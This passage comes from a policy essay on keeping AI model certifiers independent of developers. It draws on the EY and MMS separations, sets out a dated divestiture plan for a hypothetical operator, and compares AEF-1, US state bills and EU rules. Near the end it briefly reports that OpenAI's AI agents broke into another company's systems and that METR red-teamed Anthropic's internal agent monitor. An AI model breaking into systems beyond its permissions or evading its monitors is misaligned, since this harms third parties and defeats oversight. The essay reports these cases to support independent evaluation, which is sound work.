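EY voluntarily tried to go much further. Its leaders first discussed a split in 2021, when consulting was booming, and announced in September 2022 that partners would vote on it. The plan, called Project Everest, would have turned the consulting business and much of the tax practice into a public company, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Cancels Split of Audit, Consulting Units After Talks Fail* (2023). The motive was partly commercial, since a split would have let the consultants sell services to EY's audit clients, which conflict-of-interest rules largely prevented.

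EY's US firm stopped the company's break-up plan. Its audit leaders opposed letting most of the tax partners leave, arguing that this would damage audits and weaken the remaining business financially (The Irish Times, *EY US to embark on €456m cost savings after scuppering break-up plan*, 2023). Julie Boland, who ran the US firm, paused the work in March 2023, and EY's global leaders cancelled the project on 11 April. CFO Dive puts the project's cost at more than $100 million. By then the financial case had also weakened, because consulting firms' valuations had fallen and borrowing had become more expensive (The Irish Times, *EY scraps break-up plan after months of internal dissent*, 2023).

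No regulator had set a deadline for Project Everest, and nobody outside EY could penalise the firm for abandoning it. The US leaders may also have been right about audit quality, since auditors do need tax specialists. Yet the following year EY's British audit practice completed an operational separation for which a regulator had set a deadline. That separation was also much less drastic, because it let the specialists stay where they were and charge for their time.

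### The break-up of the US offshore regulator

A government can separate its own bodies much faster. The US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the division of the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions", in the words of the department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010).

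The Interior Department split up the agency in stages over a little more than 16 months. It renamed the agency in June 2010 and moved revenue collection to a separate office on 1 October. The department's *The BSEE and BOEM Separation* (2011) set out the next stage in January 2011, and on 1 October that year the department divided the rest into a leasing bureau (BOEM) and a safety bureau (BSEE). BOEM described a "crucial need for information-sharing" between the parts so that permits would not suffer. A certifier leaving an operator's group would similarly still need records and engineers' time from the developer.

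The department could move quickly because it did not need a new law or the consent of shareholders or partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* explains that no new law was needed because no statute had created the bureaus. For the same reason, a later secretary could presumably merge them again, and Congress considered bills to write the new structure into law.

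This was functional unbundling, because the leasing and safety bureaus had separate managers and missions but both still answered to the Secretary of the Interior, who could favour more drilling. The case is better evidence of how quickly a separation can be done than of how much safer it makes people, since finishing on time does not prove that inspections improved.

### Whether to tolerate common control at first

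The main reason to allow common control temporarily is that few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them work for developers. If the operator's certifier is the only competent one, closing it might mean that nobody outside the developer's own team tests the model. Even the Big Four audit firms worried about finding enough qualified independent directors when all four were recruiting at once, and an AI certifier would have fewer candidates to choose from.

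A conflicted certifier can still make a model safer. Suppose its tests lead the developer to fix 40% of the model's dangerous flaws, which nobody else would have found. The risk to each hospital that uses the model falls by 40%. But if the certificate also raises the number of hospitals using the model from four to ten, the total risk rises by 50%. The increase comes from the certificate rather than the testing, so the operator could keep the testing and describe the results as the developer's own declaration until an outside certifier is available.

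The operator can also be partly responsible for the scarcity. If its certifier has hired most of the experts and signed up most of the clients, new certifiers will struggle to start. An operator that promises to sell "once an alternative exists" could then keep control for as long as it prevents one from appearing. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed date for the sale.

A certifier also writes its first criteria in this early period, and these are hard to change once developers have designed models around them and customers have put them in contracts. Two years of common control could therefore affect the market more at the start than later. Delay also benefits the operator, because each extra month gives it more time to use its influence. Meanwhile, the certifier issues more certificates that somebody may have to recheck.

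When the certifier judges its sister company's models, these objections seem stronger than the case for tolerance, since the declaration offers most of the same benefit. The choice is harder for rivals' models. If no other certifier exists, rivals may prefer a conflicted assessment to none, especially if large customers insist on a certificate. In that case, the operator should have to accept outside control of the certifier's decisions from the start and leave by a fixed date.

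### A dated plan for the running example

Suppose the operator signs an agreement on 1 January 2027 to give up its certifier within 18 months. The dates and amounts are invented. This schedule is slightly slower than the break-up of the offshore regulator and much faster than the British audit firms' partial separation. That pace seems reasonable for a small company. The certifier is already a separate company, so the plan needs no step for legal separation.

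| Deadline | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Opened separate accounts, deposited the certifier's budget for 18 months, and begun sending its developer's models to an outside certifier |
| 31 March 2027 | Moved the certifier's staff and data out of the group's systems, and had the certifier publish its criteria |
| 30 June 2027 | Given a majority of board seats to directors whom an outside monitor appoints |
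| 31 December 2027 | Given up its other board seats and any say over staff, pay or criteria |
| 30 June 2028 | Sold all its shares to a buyer with no stake in an AI developer |

The deposit stops the operator from depriving the certifier of money during the transition. With fixed costs of 12 a year, as in the earlier example, the deposit would be 18.

An accreditor or government authority should choose the monitor, and the operator should pay the monitor's costs but have no power to dismiss the monitor. The monitor needs access to both companies' records. It publishes a report every three months and decides whether the operator has completed each step. An annual attestation by the operator would provide too little oversight and come too late in a plan this short. Until the new majority takes over in June, the monitor also has to approve the criteria and every decision on a rival's model.

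Three events should bring the remaining board steps forward to within 30 days:

- The monitor confirms that the operator or its developer tried to influence a result.
- Blind retests of rivals' models show that the certifier has been too harsh, by more than chance would plausibly explain.
- Another certifier gains accreditation for the same work, which removes the main reason for tolerating common control.

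No event should push a deadline back. An exception for poor market conditions would be especially risky, because falling valuations weakened the case for EY's split and an operator could argue every year that waiting would bring a better price.

The penalty for missing a deadline must exceed what the operator gains by waiting. If keeping control is worth 2 a month and the monitor has an 80% chance of collecting the penalty after a court fight, the penalty must exceed 2/0.8, or 2.5 a month. If the operator deposits the money in advance, collection is nearly certain, so a smaller penalty would be enough. The operator must pay the penalty itself, because a fine on the certifier would come out of the testing budget. If the sale is more than three months late, an independent trustee should sell the shares without a minimum price, under authority the operator signed over on the first day. If there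 is no suitable buyer, the trustee could transfer the shares to a charitable trust.

The last months before the sale are risky for rivals. In the earlier example, wrongly failing a rival's model gained the operator 2 but cost it 20 if the truth came out. If the truth comes out only after the sale, the operator keeps the gain and avoids the loss, however likely exposure is. The plan reduces this danger by removing the operator from the board six months before the sale. The trustee could also hold back 20 from the sale price for two years and pay it to any rival that the certifier wrongly failed because of the operator's influence.

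Existing certificates need different treatment depending on whose model they cover. Suppose the certifier has issued four to its sister company and eight to the two rivals. Withdrawing all 12 would hurt hospitals and other customers that had relied on them in good faith. The sister company's four should become provisional on 1 January and lapse on 30 June 2027 unless the outside certifier confirms them. If the outside certifier checked one model a month, it could finish by the end of April. If the operator's certifier had kept issuing one certificate a month to its sister company until the sale, the outside certifier would have 22 to check, and many of the models would be obsolete before it reached them.

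The rivals' eight certificates can stay in force, because the operator had no reason to be lenient with competitors. The outside certifier should still retest two of those models, chosen at random, in case the original certifier was careless. The operator should also pay to have the two models that were refused certificates reassessed elsewhere.

The criteria written under common control should expire on the day of the sale unless the new board readopts them after hearing from developers and customers. Anyone who wanted to keep the requirement for the developer's type of filter would then have to explain, in public and to the rivals, why no other method was good enough.

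## Common control and independence rules among AI developers and evaluators

No operator needs such a plan yet, because frontier models have no established certifier. But developers and evaluators have ties weaker than common control, through purchases, investments, staff and donations. Several laws and voluntary standards would also apply to a certifier like the one in the running example. A tie is not evidence of bias, and none of the cases below includes evidence that an evaluator changed a finding.

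### Companies that buy testing firms

Buying a testing firm gives the buyer complete control over it. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for weaknesses such as data leaks and tool misuse. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's products. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents as "coworkers", and to keep developing the open-source version.

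The announcement does not mention a certificate. Customers who run Promptfoo's tests on a product they have bought are doing something like a second-party assessment, but with the maker's own tools. OpenAI also wants Frontier to produce reports that help customers meet compliance requirements. A bank's risk committee might read a report that shows no problems without realising that the company selling the platform also owns the test. Customers comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's would have a further reason to check which tests the software runs, which the open-source code makes fairly easy.

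Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company that owns 45 software companies, bought the evaluator Haize Labs in September. Dina (2026) reports in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Haize had worked with frontier developers on adversarial testing and safeguards. Its team is now Beacon's applied AI research group, and its chief executive leads the AI system that Beacon deploys across its companies. Beacon therefore fully controls Haize, but Haize issues no certificates and Beacon is not a frontier developer. If the team later vouched for that system to Beacon's customers, it would be reviewing its own work. For now, the purchase probably matters more because it removes experienced testers from the small group of outsiders that frontier developers could hire.

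### Investors, clients and founders

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be an embedded assessor. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an embedded assessment is not a certificate.

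If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, it could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI or from learning OpenAI's secrets. But the investment was public when OpenAI chose Goodfire, so OpenAI presumably thought the risk was small. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment without knowing the size of the stake and any rights that came with it.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty, which creates the usual conflict of interest for an evaluator paid by its client. Anthropic does not own Faculty, and the arrangement involves no certificate.

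A person can also connect a developer to an evaluator. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection for them. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and then chaired its safety and security committee, which can delay the release of a model. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he sat on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and could observe the company's own board meetings.

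As one director, Kolter does not control OpenAI, and his seat gives OpenAI no control over Gray Swan. Neither role involves certifying a model. A conflict would arise if OpenAI hired Gray Swan or the committee had to weigh Gray Swan's results. Recusal can work in such a case because the other members can decide without him.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, held shares in Gray Swan. In 2024 the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of large developers. Critics objected that Gray Swan might profit from the law. Hendrycks gave up the shares that July and said he would continue to advise the company without pay. The governor vetoed the bill in September. The shares did not give Hendrycks control of a developer, and the conflict concerned demand for audits rather than the result of one. Giving up the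 shares quickly removed his financial interest, which is much easier for one person with a minority stake than for an operator that owns two companies.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a joint standards body. Discussion alone does not give any of them control, and a body that only writes standards is not a certifier. But the three companies could favour criteria that keep out newcomers, as the members of a trade association could.

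### Shared donors and staff

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes the ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and donate to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, Rajiv Dattani is on the board of METR, an evaluator that has assessed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and previously advised Transluce, another member. He also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which is responsible for the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents. His roles involve certification and connect evaluators with one another, but they do not give a developer control over any of them.

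Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assess oil companies. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether evaluators appear independent. It is a weaker test of whether they are independent, because a donor with shares in a developer may have no say over an evaluator's work, and a map of ties cannot show how much money is at stake or who can withdraw it. An evaluator with ten donors is also much safer than one with a single donor.

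METR asks its staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict of interest and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test, which resembles the SEC's question about a reasonable investor, is useful because it could cover ties that no checklist mentions, but its weakness is that METR applies it to itself.

### AEF-1 and control by a competitor

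The forum published its standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the company under assessment, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity a competitor holds in it.

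Bak-Coleman objects that section 2.2 does not bar control by a competitor. Under the clause, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa. By comparison, when two American heart associations write medical guidelines, a panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

The objection is a correct reading of section 2.2, and the CPSC's rule for toy laboratories has the same gap. AEF-1's defenders could say that it sets minimum conditions and that no developer would voluntarily admit an evaluator that its rival controls, but this defence works only while developers can freely choose their evaluators. If customers required a certificate that only one certifier could issue, a developer might have to accept a certifier that its rival controls, as in the running example.

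The wording also seems not to cover an operator that controls both companies. If a holding company owns the developer and the certifier, the developer itself does not control the certifier. An accreditor could cover this case by reading "system provider" to include the developer's owner, but amending the clause would be safer.

AEF-1's employment question is also narrow. It asks whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the provider or a direct competitor, so it does not cover recent employees, former consultants or people with job offers. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could correctly answer no to this question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this case, so METR disclosed more than the question required. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the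 previous 48 months.

After the earlier post, people involved in the forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1, which led to the second post on 3 December 2026. The best answer to the point about competitors is in an open letter the forum had already published in September.

### The September letter and the Brundage proposals

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on all frontier developers to admit independent evaluators. Under its conditions, "frontier AI companies" should not own or govern an embedded evaluator. The plural covers competitors as well as the company under assessment. Evaluators also should not have other significant business with these companies or accept rewards that depend on the evaluation's findings.

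The letter therefore closes the gap that Bak-Coleman identified, but only for owners that are frontier AI companies. It might not cover an investor or holding company that builds no AI itself. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire would probably be acceptable, since investing is not the same as owning or governing. The condition on other business could be harder for Accenture to meet, because it is a large consulting firm that may have other work with the developers its AI arm assesses.

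More than 100 people signed the letter, including the heads of several evaluators, which stand to gain work if developers agree. The letter is an unenforceable appeal, and it describes AEF-1 as one example of terms that still need to be standardised and enforced.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be third parties free from commercial and political influence. They propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. Cooling-off periods would cover the former employees whom AEF-1's question does not cover, but would also keep more of the few available experts from doing work they know how to do.

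The same proposals grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the developer. A certifier that shares an operator with the developer might have excellent access to the developer's records and so appear to deserve a high grade. But customers would also need to rule out deception by the certifier, and better access would not help with that. An AI audit scheme should therefore report access and independence separately.

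### The White House accord and American laws

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much less specific. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Desai complains, the accord does not define independence, so an operator could apparently keep its promise of an outside audit by hiring a certifier it controls. Desai would have assessors disclose commercial relationships before they begin and submit to independent quality review. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, that would be a good time to add such terms.

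Section 10(d) of SB 315, an Illinois law, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent ..." of their compliance with that section (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" from frontier companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

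The operator's certifier would almost certainly fail this test for its sister company's model. Whether it could audit rivals' models depends on whether it must be financially independent of all frontier developers or only the one it audits. Illinois names no authority to approve auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor qualifies. A favourable audit would show that a developer complied with the section, including the requirement to publish a safety framework, but would not certify that a particular model is safe.

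Several states and members of Congress prefer to approve the verifiers themselves. Kalkar and colleagues compare the laws and bills as of October 2026:

- **California** passed a voluntary scheme, SB 813, under which a state agency designates verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law makes AI auditors register by 2029.
- **Connecticut** will run a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases.
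- **Ohio** is considering a voluntary licence for verifiers that are independent of the AI industry. The state could revoke it if a verifier lost its independence.
- **The FRONTIER AI Act**, a federal bill, would require assessments every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department.
- **The Great American AI Act**, a federal discussion draft, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, license verifiers of frontier models.

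Unlike the Illinois approach, licensing lets an official examine who owns a verifier before it assesses anything. But this helps only if the licensing criteria cover the owner's other companies. Ohio's requirement of independence from the whole industry seems strict enough to exclude the operator's certifier. The effect of the FRONTIER AI Act would depend largely on how the Commerce Department applied the licensing test.

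Two provisions could weaken the incentives for honesty. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on independent verification, and Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. If lawsuits account for half of the certifier's loss of 20 in the illustrative model, then without them a separate certifier passes a bad product until the chance of exposure reaches 1/10, or 10%, instead of 5%. With L = 50, the operator's limit rises from 14.3% to 10/60, or 16.7%. Connecticut's rule on evidence could have a similar effect by reducing what the developer expects to lose in court. This would fairly reward an honest certificate, but it would also give the developer another reason to obtain a false one.

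### European rules

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is the clearest rule on independence from competitors. It requires notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric identification systems, to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and certain other businesses with an economic interest in the system. The model clauses in the EU's Decision 768 do not mention competitors, so the AI Act is stricter than the general pattern for EU product law.

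Article 31 also bars the body, its top managers and its assessors from taking a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. They may not do anything that might conflict with their independent judgment, particularly consultancy. The operator's certifier could hardly claim to be independent of its sister company, whether that company is the developer being assessed or a competitor of that developer, so it would have to refuse all three developers' systems.

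This article does not cover the general-purpose models in the running example. A code of practice asks its signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose what EU law calls systemic risks. It makes exceptions, including one for a developer that looks for such evaluators in good time and cannot find any.

The EU's AI Office is working out which AI evaluators should count as independent. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the discussion. The office wants to score evaluators on qualifications and independence, and says they should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants asked for clarifications, including how the office would score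 financial and managerial independence, and the office's views may still change.

A score can reflect degrees of dependence better than a single threshold. But if the office added the scores together, an evaluator could make up for weak independence with strong technical skills. The operator's certifier might benefit, since it would probably employ excellent engineers. A minimum score for independence would prevent this. The office's phrase also refers only to the provider's influence, so its criteria should name competitors, as Article 31 does, and common owners.

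### The running example under each rule

The table assumes that the operator owns both companies through a holding company that builds nothing. The answers follow the wording of each rule, and an authority might interpret some rules differently.

| Rule or proposal | May the certifier assess its sister company's model? | May it assess the rivals' models? |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, but it must disclose any stake a competitor holds |
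| September letter | Only if the holding company is not a "frontier AI company" | Only if the holding company is not a "frontier AI company" |
| Brundage and colleagues | No | Probably not |
| White House accord | Apparently yes | Apparently yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Almost certainly not | Unclear |
| Ohio's bill | Not as a licensed verifier | Not as a licensed verifier |
| AI Act, Article 31 | No, if the article covered these models | No, if the article covered these models |
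| AI Office's proposal | Probably not | Probably yes |

An operator could change some of these answers just by rearranging its companies. If the developer owned the certifier directly, AEF-1 would bar the assessment of the developer's own model, and the letter would bar all three. But the operator has practically the same power when a holding company sits above both. A better clause would cover any person or company that can direct the evaluator and has a significant interest in the developer under assessment or in one of its competitors.

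### Who decides what evaluators publish

A developer can influence an evaluator through a contract without owning it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company should not edit the main findings that outside reviewers release. OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises a Reuters report, based on two people who knew about the negotiations, that both companies nevertheless wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. One of the two said that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

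Anthropic answered that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts.

A developer with the right to approve a report can also block it. Suppose that evaluators complete ten assessments, of which six are favourable, and developers block three of the four unfavourable ones. Even if every published report is accurate, readers see six favourable reports out of seven, or 86%, when the true share is 60%. If developers had to announce each assessment when it began, readers would at least know that three reports were missing.

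According to Stan, the companies feared that embedded reviewers could take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having the developer's staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would reduce leaks but make evaluators more dependent on a single client. A firm with three equal clients already gets a third of its fees from each, well above the usual warning level, and a firm limited to one client gets all its fees from that client.

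Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, limiting what they can take off site and imposing cooling-off periods. They would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The forum's letter has a similar rule. OpenAI's stated position is fairly close to these proposals, and Anthropic's approach to new evaluators is less close.

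The companies' fears also strengthen the case against common control. A developer that worries an independent reviewer might one day work for a rival should worry more about a reviewer whose owner already controls a rival.

### Strict rules and scarce experts

Strict independence rules could leave too few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. The two groups often share social networks and views about AI risk, so hiring more people from the same circle may add less independence than expected. Developers make the shortage worse because they decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026), and evaluators without access have little chance to gain experience.

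The effect of an independence rule depends on how widely it applies. Suppose there are ten qualified evaluators and three developers, and each developer has minor ties to three evaluators, with no overlap. If a tie disqualifies an evaluator only from assessing that developer, each developer still has seven to choose from. If a tie to any developer disqualifies an evaluator from all frontier work, only one evaluator remains, and it would have a monopoly.

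A sensible rule would therefore treat control more strictly than weaker ties. An evaluator controlled by a developer or its owner should not assess that developer or its competitors. Few evaluators would fail this test today, since none of the ties described above clearly gives a frontier developer control over an evaluator that still assesses its competitors. Former employment and small shareholdings could lead to disclosure or recusal from particular assessments. Kalkar and colleagues endorse recusal for people who own shares in the company under assessment, or whose immediate family do.

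Developers' in-house expertise is also a weaker excuse for common control than it was a year ago. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave METR access by agreement, without owning it. In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators could not query the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Outsiders can evidently do useful work, but six days is far too short for an assessment that hospitals and banks would rely on.

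Independent evaluators are not enough if they examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An AI authority that spent all its effort on ownership rules could also end up requiring audits that are too narrow.

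### Pooled fees, assigned evaluators and insurance

Several proposals would stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes developers pay into a common fund, with fees based on the amount and complexity of the work. An administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither group could veto. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign their work, but developers would choose whether to pay the fees. A voluntary scheme is easier to start, but the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

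The Gujarat trial gives some support to combining assignment, central payment and repeat tests. In the illustrative model, this combination would help with an ordinary certifier but do little about common control. A separate certifier passes a bad product to keep V, the profit it makes on later work for the developer. If an administrator assigns that work, V falls to zero and the certifier has nothing to gain from leniency. But the operator's limit doesn't depend on V, so it stays at 14.3%. The administrator must also prevent the certifier from testing its sister company's model or rivals' models. Otherwise, in a simple lottery among ten evaluators, each developer would have a one in ten chance of drawing the operator's certifier.

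An organization funded by an irrevocable trust can still depend on the donor. Meta put $130 million into such a trust to fund six years of work by its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on Meta for further payments. A certifier endowed through a similar trust would also rely on its operator when the money ran low, which is a reason for Kalkar and colleagues to prefer compulsory fees.

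Insurers might also pay for assessments. They have good reason to want accurate ones, because they pay if a dangerous model causes damage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit coverage when buying from frontier developers.

However, insurance without independent testing could make common control more dangerous. Suppose an outside insurer covers damages that make up 30 of the developer's loss of 50. The operator then bears only the remaining 20 plus the certifier's loss of 20, so it passes a bad product whenever the chance of exposure is below 10/40, or 25%, compared with 14.3% without insurance. An insurer that accepted the operator's own certificate as proof of safety would encourage lenient certification and have to pay for the resulting damages. The insurer should choose the evaluator itself and make coverage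 depend on the result.
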